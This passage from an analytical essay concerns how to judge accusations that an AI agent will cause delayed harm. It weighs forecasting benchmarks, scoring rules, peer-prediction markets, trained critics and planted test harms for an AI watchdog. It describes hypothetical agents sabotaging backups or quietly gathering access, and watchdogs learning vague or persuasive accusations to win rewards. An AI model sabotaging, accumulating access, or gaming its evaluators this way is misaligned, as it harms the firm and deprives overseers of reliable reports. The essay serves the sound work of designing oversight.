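Suppose two forecasters predict how many services a bad release will stop. Both give a 50% chance that it will stop two. The first puts the other 50% on ten services, and the second puts it on 60. The release then stops two. The first forecaster's CRPS is 2 (8 × 0.25) and the second's is 14.5 (58 × 0.25), so the second gets a much larger penalty for exaggerating. If the evaluator had only asked whether more than five services would stop, both would have said 50% and scored 0.25.

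### AI forecasters and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI forecasters with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and from platforms where people bet on or predict events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

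The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. None of these results is good evidence of a difference in accuracy, but a contest with too few settled questions would not detect a difference even if it existed.

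The Forecasting Research Institute lists several reasons for caution. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and this estimate becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlap substantially, and the rankings may change as more questions resolve. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be out yet.

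Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes stronger objections. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which have been more accurate in experiments. It also objects that the questions were unlike those it gets from decision-makers, who often ask about new situations with little data.

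The most important objection for an evaluator is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and in an earlier test GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that nobody appears to have checked, examined 527 ForecastBench entries. It found that none of the entries with enough settled market questions reliably beat the market price after correcting for the number of entries. The superforecasters didn't either, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse than people. But a forecaster of accusation (c) would have no price to copy, because nobody runs a betting market on one firm's billing service.

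In contests on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, people and AI systems compete at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. The large margin by which Metaculus's professional forecasters once beat AI, which Good Judgment cites, has nearly disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was about 20 points. Individually, four of the professionals still ranked above every AI system. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won another of the platform's contests, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. The claim of rough parity therefore has support from outside ForecastBench,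 at least for the questions in these contests.

### How far ahead the scored questions look

Those questions mostly resolve within a few months. A system can enter the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, and a preliminary ranking after about ten days. Dominus gives the leading entry's name as "Cassi-2026-05-10". If that is the date of its forecasts, the ones behind the July announcement can have looked at most about 12 weeks ahead. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, competitors began forecasting on 7 January and the events resolved by May, less than five months later.

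ForecastBench also has longer-range questions, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written earlier in 2026, notes that many were still open and that the settled ones tended to cover short-range topics with plenty of data.

The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that tested people over somewhat longer periods. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, but 300 days is still well short of the backup job's 14 months. Rough parity with superforecasters over 12 weeks doesn't show how quickly either group's accuracy declines after that.

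### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues collected some of the only evidence on this over much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, they asked people with professional knowledge of world politics how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

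The researchers compared specialists in each subject with the other participants, whom they called generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results as the *area under the curve*, or AUC. For forecasts of which countries would become nuclear powers, the AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that became one than to a randomly chosen country that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

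| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. Someone who knew the overall rate of change in advance and forecast it for every country and period would have scored about 0.078. On borders, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for generalists).

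These results are remarkable, but they rest on very few people and events. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed status in the whole period. Participants guessed quickly, usually finishing the nuclear questions in about an hour. They could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of all their answers were zero.

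Many of the questions were probably easy, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Rating Brazil and Sweden below Pakistan, for example, took little insight. The hardest case was Iran, to which the specialists gave an average chance of 52% over 25 years, slightly higher than the generalists did. Iran did not declare itself a nuclear power. If it had, the specialists would still have had an advantage, but they could have lost it if other countries in the region had followed.

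One explanation for the difference between the two subjects is that nuclear weapons have well-understood requirements. A government needs the technology, the money and a reason to accept the international consequences, and specialists can check each of these. Borders change for many reasons, and knowing about one dispute may not help much in forecasting another.

A forecaster as good as the nuclear specialists would be very useful to an evaluator. Someone who acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the countries that went nuclear and wrongly suspected 4% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. If the forecaster had evidence that the watchdog lacked, that would be enough to raise the probability that a watchdog's flag is right from 7.4% to about 62%. But the specialists had decades of earlier cases to learn from, and nobody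 has a comparable history of AI agents that gained a firm's trust and later betrayed it.

### Growth that may suddenly stop

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found circumstances in which a more capable AI forecaster could be the wrong choice for a long-range question. They built ForecastBench-Sim, a set of forecasting questions about Freeciv games between AI players. A model reads a description of a game at one moment and predicts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population at seven later points. The games are new, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data.

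For each quantity, the model gives five figures, including a low one and a high one. It estimates a 10% chance that the outcome will fall below the low figure and a 90% chance that it will fall below the high one. Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with CRPS and compared each model's accuracy with its general capability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if more capable models are always more accurate and −1 if they are always less accurate. Across 28 models, the correlation was +0.67 for the nearest point and −0.42 for the furthest. More capable models therefore tended to be more accurate at the nearest point and less accurate at the furthest, though the second correlation is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

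The cause seems to be growth that speeds up and then stops abruptly. For example, a civilisation's treasury may grow faster and faster until a war empties it. The more capable models were better at detecting the growth and raised their high estimates to match, but barely changed their low ones. When the growth stopped, their high estimates were far above the outcome.

Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut them back. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 for the epidemics but +0.61 for a control series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way, so a sudden drop alone doesn't make more capable models forecast worse.

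Real data gave similar results. For American measles cases from 1928 to 1962, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. This is the most convincing of the real examples because it includes every season with adequate records. The effect also appeared for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen those cases knowing that the growth had ended. It did not appear for influenza, which rises less steeply.

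Scoring only yes-or-no answers would have hidden all this. On the yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, more capable models did better (correlation +0.45). The correlation was also positive (+0.50) when Merrill and colleagues took the models' five-number forecasts for the quantities most prone to decline and converted them into yes-or-no probabilities. A question such as whether a treasury will grow has a single cut-off, so a model that expects it to double and one that expects it to grow a thousandfold can get the same score. ForecastBench also uses yes-or-no questions, although the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about whole distributions in autumn 2026.

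The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because these tests usually gave the models numbers without saying what the numbers measured. For a group of 23 models, adding one sentence saying that the data concerned a communicable disease weakened the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Similar context made no difference for hyperinflation. The response from Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, mentioned that Brazil's inflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Stronger models released since then may behave differently.

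An accusation that an agent is accumulating resources often relies on projecting recent growth into the future. Suppose the number of services that load the agent's package has doubled each quarter, from 15 to 30 to 60. An AI forecaster might project 960 within another year, although the firm has only 200 services and someone would probably intervene long before then. The evaluator should therefore ask what could stop the growth before accepting a forecast of the harm's size.

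### Decisions that only later work can settle

Merrill and colleagues studied quantities, but an evaluator may also have to judge whether a particular action was a good idea. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built TASTE-BENCH to test how well models make such judgments before the consequences appear. It has 502 questions drawn from records of AI agents doing software engineering and machine-learning research. For each question, the model sees an agent's work up to a point where it could go in either of two directions, and must choose the better one. The correct answer is determined from the later part of the record, which the model cannot see.

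Each model answered every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Pan and colleagues sorted the questions by when the deciding evidence appeared. When the record already contained a decisive fact, the average score of 14 models was 62.3%. When the evidence appeared only after substantial further work or a completed test, the average was 21.0%, no better than guessing. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, scored 0.2 points lower on its highest reasoning setting than on its lowest.

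Some of this decline comes from how the researchers sorted the questions, since a model that lacks the deciding evidence will do worse. Many questions also came from points where an agent had chosen wrongly, which makes them harder than typical decisions. And "later" here means later in the same task, not a year later. Still, the result is a reason not to trust an AI's confident opinion about an action merely because the AI has thought about it for a long time.

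Pan and colleagues also improved this kind of judgment by training a model on explanations from another model that had access to the right answers. The trained model then made better choices on new tasks. This method requires known outcomes, and delayed harms supply far fewer of them than an agent's short tasks do.

### Why tests on past events leave the question open

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use a *back-test*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if they were still in the future. If back-tests worked well, researchers could measure long-range accuracy in an afternoon. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the results can be misleading.

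The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in October 2026 back-tests a forecaster on whether a certain package will cause an outage before the end of 2028. The researcher can only include the question if its answer is already known, and more than two years before the deadline, the only answer that can be known is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids the problem but rules out most recent long-range questions.

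A search engine can also give the model information from after the supposed forecast date. Web pages change while their listed dates stay the same, and search engines rank old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. The model's training data may also include events after its official cut-off. Even a model with no later information could find old human forecasts of the same event and copy them.

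Longer periods make the problem worse. To back-test a 25-year forecast today, researchers would need a model with no information about events after 2001. They could train one only on old text, but its results might not apply to a modern system trained on far more material. Astral Codex Ten describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI as the ideal experiment.

A back-test over 14 months is more practical, but all its questions come from the same period, which is also a problem when a simulator is tested on the firm's past. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting in 2023 what American politics would look like in 2025. A forecaster could assume that one party would win the 2024 election and base every answer on that assumption. That one guess would give it an even chance of scoring very well on hundreds of questions. Similarly, a thousand forecasts about AI agents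 may all depend on whether the current generation of agents is prone to sabotage.

Most of these faults make a forecaster look better than it is, so here too a failure is more informative than a success.

### Checks that need no outcome

An evaluator can find some bad forecasts immediately by asking several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent with the laws of probability. For example, Tetlock and colleagues reminded their participants that the chance of something happening within ten years can't be lower than the chance of it happening within five.

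| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| A longer period cannot carry less risk | 30% chance of an outage by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2028 |
| Adding a detail cannot make an event more likely | 15% chance of an outage, 20% chance of an outage that the agent causes on purpose |
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 40% chance of an outage, 75% chance of no outage |
| The overall risk must be the average of the risks in each case, weighted by how likely the cases are | 50% chance that someone reviews releases; 5% risk with a review, 25% without; 30% overall (it should be 15%) |
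| The links must multiply to the direct answer | Five links at 80% each, 70% overall |

Bets show why such answers must be wrong. Suppose the watchdog in the first row would trade bets that pay $1, at the prices its forecasts imply. A sceptic could sell it a bet on an outage by the end of 2027 for 30 cents and buy one on an outage by the end of 2028 for 20 cents. If there is an outage in 2027, both bets pay and cancel out. If the first outage comes in 2028, only the bet the sceptic bought pays. The sceptic keeps the 10-cent difference in every case, so we can tell without waiting until 2028 that at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

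These checks work best if the forecaster can't see all the questions together. The evaluator can put each question to a separate copy of an AI forecaster, much as a debater can cross-examine a separate copy of its opponent. Large differences between the copies' answers would suggest that the forecaster is responding to the wording or making up figures.

Consistent answers can still be completely wrong. A forecaster who gives every accusation a 0.5% chance, or who derives every answer from the same false assumption, may pass every consistency check. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that two errors can cancel out. Someone who overestimates the risk for the first five years, and then barely raises the estimate for 25 years, may end up closer to the truth than someone who makes the same initial mistake but applies the formula correctly. Consistency checks are therefore better for rejecting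 a forecast than for confirming one, and paying forecasters for consistency alone would do little to make them accurate.

### Which of the three accusations suit a forecast

Accusation (a) suits a forecast well. The open questions are whether the job will survive and whether the firm will need a backup before anyone notices, and a forecaster can get base rates for both from the firm's records. A good forecast would show how much damage to expect, but it would not be evidence of who wrote the job or why.

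Accusation (c) is only partly suitable for forecasting. Whether the billing service will still load new versions automatically next March is a short-range question with a clear answer, and AI systems now do well on similar questions. Whether the agent will use that access to do harm is much harder to forecast, because there are so few past cases from which to estimate a base rate. The evaluator should get separate forecasts for the two questions, so that a well-founded forecast for the first does not make a guess about the second seem more credible.

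Accusation (b) names no particular damage, so it is not yet a forecasting question. The watchdog could fix that by specifying an event and a date, but an agent with spare access and money could do harm in many ways, so forecasting its behaviour is more like forecasting a disputed border than a nuclear programme. Forecasters might also misjudge what such an agent will be able to do by 2028. Astral Codex Ten notes that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year, although some experts think this may be one long run of bad luck. Unless a forecaster has evidence about the agent that the watchdog did not already use, the best estimate may still be the 7.4% that the evaluator started with.

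## Keeping the accuser honest when the outcome is years away

A watchdog that exaggerates about 2028 won't get a bad score for two years, because nobody will know the answer until then. Its developers have to reward something in the meantime, usually the evaluator's verdict. The watchdog then learns to make accusations that evaluators believe, much as the shopping chatbot in Liang and colleagues' experiments learned to earn high ratings before customers knew what they had bought.

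### Rewards that favour vagueness or silence

Suppose, using invented figures, that a watchdog earns one point when the evaluator accepts its report and nothing otherwise. It suspects that the agent has tampered with the backups, with a 10% chance of being right. If it reports that a particular job will switch them off on 3 December 2027, the evaluator will read the script and accept the report only if it is true, so the report earns 0.1 points on average. The watchdog could instead report that the agent "is quietly acquiring the means to cripple the firm". Nothing in the logs can refute that, and if a worried evaluator accepts 40% of such reports, each earns 0.4 points on average.

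The vague version earns four times as many points. If the watchdog were 90% sure about the job, the precise report would earn 0.9 points and be better than the vague one. This reward therefore produces vague accusations mainly when the evidence is weak.

Penalising claims that nobody confirms is an obvious correction, but it can discourage well-founded warnings about distant harm. Suppose a report earns one point if someone confirms it within 90 days and loses one point otherwise. An ordinary fault with an 80% chance of confirmation is still worth reporting, because the report earns 0.6 points on average. But a watchdog might be 95% sure that the agent will misuse its package in 2028 and see only a 10% chance that anything will confirm this within 90 days. Reporting it would lose 0.8 points on average, so the watchdog stays silent and scores zero.

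An accuser could still report the backup job under this rule, because reading the script confirms the accusation in minutes. The penalty suppresses accusations (b) and (c), in which the harm depends on a decision the agent has not yet made. Moving the deadline to the end of 2028 would solve this in theory, but developers cannot wait two years to find out whether to reward a report.

### Scoring against other forecasters

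*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without knowing the outcome. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. The method can also score the claim that the damage would not have happened otherwise, which no later event settles.

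For example, the teams might estimate the chance that a release of the agent's package stops the billing service before the end of 2028. If the watchdog is on one team and the other team's median is 12%, the watchdog loses 0.0009 points (0.03²) for answering 15% and 0.61 points (0.78²) for answering 90%.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other might produce a shared guess rather than honest forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that somebody does, only 500 million remains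 an equilibrium. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modelling to match her, provided they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

A second model assumes that forecasters care at least a little about the truth. Each puts in effort to get a noisy but unbiased estimate of the right answer, and more effort makes the estimate less noisy. A forecaster's own estimate is then the best guess of both the truth and the others' average report, so reporting it is the best way both to be accurate and to match the others. A larger prize also leads forecasters to put in more effort.

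This argument fails when forecasters have private information. A forecaster who has read an article that nobody on the other team will find does best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because, if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9^50).

That is a poor remedy for a watchdog, whose job is to notice what everyone else has missed. If only the watchdog has read the backup script, it may believe there is a 61% chance that the backups will stop but expect the other team to say 1%. It would then get the highest reward by answering 1%. The evaluator would have to give both teams the script before they forecast, and reward the watchdog separately for finding it.

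### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters learn from one another. They arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If the previous forecast was p, the watchdog's is q and the final one is r, the watchdog receives:

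payment = r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table shows the payment when the previous forecast was 10%.

| Watchdog's forecast | Final forecast 10% | Final forecast 50% | Final forecast 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.37 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| 90% | −1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

In each column the watchdog earns most by matching the final forecast. If it believes 50% and expects the last forecaster to agree, it should say 50%. But if saying 90% would pull every later forecast up to 90%, as in the last column, the watchdog would earn 1.76 instead of 0.51, and the market would again reward persuasion.

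The design therefore scores each forecaster only against someone at least k places later, and pays the last k a flat fee. By then k more people have added information of their own, and the watchdog's influence has faded. Srinivasan and colleagues proved a limit on how much influence remains. If each later forecaster has one clue that points the right way 70% of the time, 45 of them are enough for the watchdog to expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of its own honest belief, whatever it reports. With a large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that it pays best as long as the others are honest too.

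There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number, but that one pays nothing because nobody improves on the forecast before.

The proof requires the clues to be independent once the true answer is fixed. This is hard to satisfy in a dispute about one firm's package, because 45 AI models reading the same change log provide roughly one independent clue. The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about the payment, but the accused system, or whoever built it, may care more about the verdict.

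### Paying for evidence

Both methods reward a probability and leave the reasons for it hidden. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, pay for evidence as well. Their payment is:

payment = β(new) × ln q − β(old) × ln p

Here q is the probability that the trader gave to the market's final result, and p is the probability that the previous trader gave to it. The number β sets how much money is at stake, and it falls as good evidence accumulates.

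Suppose the market stands at 50% and the watchdog submits a change log that lowers β from 10 to 8. If it leaves the forecast at 50%, it receives 2 × 0.69, or about 1.4 points, whatever the result. If the market had stood at 95%, the same log would have earned about 0.4 points on average, because evidence is worth less when the question seems nearly settled. This partly solves the problem of silence, since the watchdog can earn points for a suspicious log without predicting what the agent will do in 2028.

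Where no outcome will arrive in time, the market closes after a set number of pieces of evidence and settles by lottery. If a is the share of the evidence that supports harm and b the share that supports no harm, then:

chance of settling as "harm" = e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))

The lower the setting τ, the more closely the lottery follows the evidence. When 14 of 20 pieces of evidence support harm, the market settles as "harm" 88% of the time if τ is 0.2 and 52% of the time if τ is 5.

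The market's designers may have to accept the second figure, because a trader could withhold inconvenient evidence to change the result. Hossain and colleagues proved that, with two possible results, withholding evidence can shift the chance of either by at most w/(2τ), where w is the trader's share of all the evidence. In an accusation of delayed harm, the watchdog may well supply half the evidence. Limiting its influence to five percentage points then requires a τ of 5, which makes the result little better than a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that anyone can still count the evidence directly.

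They also proved that the organiser's loss has a fixed limit, that traders do best to report their true beliefs, and that the organiser can make any gain from withholding evidence as small as it likes. But when the market settles by lottery, those beliefs are about how the market will settle, which may differ from whether the agent will do harm.

All this depends on someone rejecting false, irrelevant or duplicate evidence, since the proofs cover traders who withhold evidence but not those who fabricate it. Hossain and colleagues assign the job to a language model. Anyone who thinks it has made a mistake can stake money to challenge the decision, and they lose the money if the model does not change it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure.

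Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a question with a known answer. Evidence about an agent's intentions is much harder to count. Forty unused permissions would outnumber one script that disables the backups, although the script is far stronger evidence about whether the agent is dangerous.

### When the forecasters share a mistake

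These methods use agreement, or evidence that a judge accepts, in place of the truth, so they can reward an error that everyone shares. If nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the nine are AI reviewers that learned from similar data and err on the same cases, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. When these reviewers are wrong, they all agree, so a score based on agreement gives each of them full marks.

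Karger and colleagues' answer is to choose forecasters with good records, because there is no point in imitating the biases of people known to be accurate. They also suggest using more than two teams. Neither measure helps much if the good records come from short-range questions and all the teams run on similar models.

Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, offer a more technical reply. Their score adjusts for bias in the majority's opinion instead of assuming the majority is correct. It works under certain conditions, including a small gap in score between the best expert and the second best. But if every expert makes the same error, there is no disagreement from which to detect it, so correcting it would probably require some cases with known answers. Liu and Helmbold note that peer scores can help use a limited supply of these cases more efficiently.

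Some experiments have compared such scores with real outcomes. In Karger and colleagues' first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. The researchers offered one group prizes for coming close to the real outcomes and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for real outcomes did slightly better.

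This is encouraging, but participants earned the reward by matching an expert panel that was more accurate than they were. The study did not test whether ordinary forecasters can keep one another honest.

The second study is closer to a delayed-harm accusation. In August 2020, two separate teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. The teams' rankings of the policies were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

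The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which can be checked. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for all of 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September. That date was nearly 14 months after the forecasts, about the same delay as the backup job's. The pandemic was unusually hard to predict, and forecasters rewarded for real outcomes might have done no better. Still, these errors show that two teams can agree closely about the effects of an action while being badly wrong about the future.

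Evidence from related methods is mixed. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) ran an experiment comparing markets that settle themselves with ordinary ones, and concluded that the self-settling markets could be as accurate. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used peer-prediction scores to decide which forecasters to trust more, and improved the combined forecasts in 14 sets of human predictions. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an early test in which people with no incentive to be truthful reported more honestly than people whose pay depended on their peers. The payments had encouraged people to coordinate on untrue answers. The same review criticises a 2020 study of peer scoring for long-term forecasts because its method had nothing to do with the long term.

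In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue for reciprocal scoring on long-range dangers but acknowledge that the gains might be modest and limited to one to five years ahead. All three accusations against the firm's agent fall within that range.

### Learning from tasks that end quickly

Another approach is to train the watchdog on actions whose results arrive within minutes, and hope that its judgment carries over to slower ones. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, did the first part of this for AI agents that handle customer requests:

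1. An agent worked through 500 simulated retail tasks, such as refunds and exchanges, five times each.
2. A group of AI reviewers marked every action as valid or faulty and explained why. They could use information hidden from the agent, such as the correct sequence of actions.
3. The researchers trained a small model, the critic, to reproduce these verdicts and explanations using only what was known when the agent acted.

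The reviewers therefore have some of the benefit of hindsight, which the critic lacks. In use, the critic checks each action before the agent carries it out and sends faulty ones back for revision.

The table compares critics paired with the same agent. The false-alarm rates are calculated from Saeidi and colleagues' counts of the valid actions each critic flagged and did not flag.

| Critic | Valid actions wrongly flagged | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
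|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, not specially trained | 66% | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Trained, 4 billion weights | 18% | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained, 8 billion weights | 15% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The trained critics and GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, caught a similar share of the faulty actions. But GPT-4.1 raised so many false alarms that the agent did worse with its help than without it. The trained critics made the agent more consistent, though not more likely to succeed on a single attempt.

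A false-alarm rate of 15% is tolerable when about a quarter of actions are faulty, as they were here, but not when only 1 in 200 is faulty. If 100 of 20,000 actions were harmful, even a critic that caught all of them would also flag 2,985 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be right.

The training transferred unevenly to other kinds of work, even without a longer delay. The researchers trained critics and agents only on retail tasks, then tested them in pairs on airline, telecom and telehealth tasks. On telecom, the larger pair solved 27.8% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 5.6% for the original untrained model of the same size. On airline tasks, the smaller pair solved 10%, compared with 24% for its untrained counterpart. The telecom and telehealth tests had about 20 tasks each, so a few tasks could change their results considerably.

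A deeper reason to doubt that the skill extends to harms a year away is that the critic looks for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools, all of which are already present when the agent acts. Saeidi and colleagues list the failure to model an action's later consequences as a limitation. Such a critic might well catch the backup job, which breaks an obvious rule, but it would probably miss an agent that collects access rights through a series of permitted requests. Pan and colleagues' results support this doubt, since models did no better than guessing when the deciding evidence appeared only after much more work.

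A firm could try the same training method on its own old records. Reviewers who know what happened in the following 14 months could mark actions from the summer of 2025, and the critic would learn only from information available at the time. The firm could then test the critic on actions with delays of a week, a month and a year to see how quickly its accuracy falls as the delay grows. Most of the harm in those records would be accidental, though, so the critic would learn little about sabotage.

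### Planting harms with known answers

Deliberate harms with known answers are easiest to get by making them. In a *planted case*, testers put a delayed harm into a system on purpose, so they know the right verdict without waiting. For the firm's watchdog they might proceed as follows:

1. Copy some of the firm's real systems and records.
2. Insert harmful changes, such as a job that will disable the backups in 14 months. Keep a list of them and make sure they cannot run outside the copy.
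3. Insert harmless changes that look similar, such as a job that will close an old account in 14 months.
4. Mix these with ordinary work, so that the watchdog cannot tell which cases are tests.
5. Reward the watchdog for naming the harmful change and what it will do, and penalise it for accusing the harmless one.

A vague warning that the agent is dangerous scores nothing under this scheme, because it doesn't identify the change. The watchdog loses points if it stays silent about delayed harms. If the testers pass the watchdog's reports to evaluators who don't know the answers, they can measure how often it persuades them of something false.

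The resulting rates are less precise than they look. If the watchdog finds 40 of 50 planted harms and wrongly flags 10 of 200 harmless changes, its measured hit rate is 80% and its measured false-alarm rate is 5%. Allowing only for chance, the true hit rate could be about 67% to 89%, and the true false-alarm rate about 3% to 9%. If 1 action in 200 is harmful, anywhere from about 4% to 14% of its flags could be correct. The false-alarm rate also depends on how suspicious the testers made the harmless changes look, so they should measure it on a sample of ordinary actions as well.

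The closest measurements so far come from AgentMonBench, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of altered software. Even the best model fell well short of a full score, although the models were told to look for alterations and a watchdog in daily use would not be.

Planted cases test the watchdog only on the kinds of harm that the testers thought of. If it catches 80% of the harms that resemble the planted ones and 20% of the rest, and real harms are split evenly between the two groups, the test will show a hit rate of 80% when the true rate is 50%. Training the watchdog on planted cases can widen this gap, because it may learn to recognise the testers' habits, such as the way they write dates.

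Testers can estimate the gap by leaving a whole category of harm out of the watchdog's training. For example, they could train it on dormant jobs and test it on seeded dependencies, ideally designed by a different team. If its score fell from 80% to 30%, that would be a reason to worry that it may also miss harms nobody has imagined. The test is only a partial guide to those harms, because the testers had to think of the omitted category themselves.

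Accusation (b) is the hardest to plant because the testers have to create an intention rather than a file. They could train one agent to gather access for later sabotage and another to gather the same access for honest reasons, then ask the watchdog to tell them apart. An agent trained to sabotage may leave clues that one with its own hidden motive would not, so success on this test would be weaker evidence than success at finding dormant jobs.

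## Waiting, and watching for early signs

If no other method settles the accusation, the evaluator can wait and watch. The firm might keep the agent running under observation for a year. If no harm appears in that time, the accusation becomes less likely, but how much less depends on how long a real harm would have stayed hidden.

### What a quiet period proves

Let p be the probability that the accusation is true before the wait, and let S(t) be the chance that a real harm would still be hidden at time t. If nothing has happened by then:

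updated probability = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

The likelihood-ratio rule applies when no harm has appeared by time t. The probability of this is S(t) if the accusation is true and 1 if it is false (ignoring coincidental accidents), so the likelihood ratio is S(t).

Suppose p is 30%, as it was in the earlier example after a positive test. If a real harm is equally likely to appear in any month and takes 24 months on average, S(t) is e^(−t/24). That is 0.78 after six months and 0.61 after twelve, so six quiet months lower the probability to 25% and twelve lower it to 21%. Lowering it to 5% would take more than four quiet years.

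The table compares this case with three others, all starting from 30%.

| How a real harm would appear | After 6 quiet months | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, mean delay 6 months | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| Constant risk, mean delay 24 months | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| The same, but the firm would notice only half of such harms | 28% | 26% | 23% |
| Fixed trigger date 14 months away | 30% | 30% | 0% |

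Waiting works well against an impatient saboteur. It reveals nothing about the backup job for 14 months, because until then the job would behave the same way whether or not it was going to disable the backups. After that, checking the backups will show whether the job disabled them.

The third row is probably closest to real life. S(t) is the chance that the harm is still *hidden*, which includes harm that has happened but that nobody has recognised. For example, a firm using the NuGet packages could have been sabotaged for months and counted those months as quiet.

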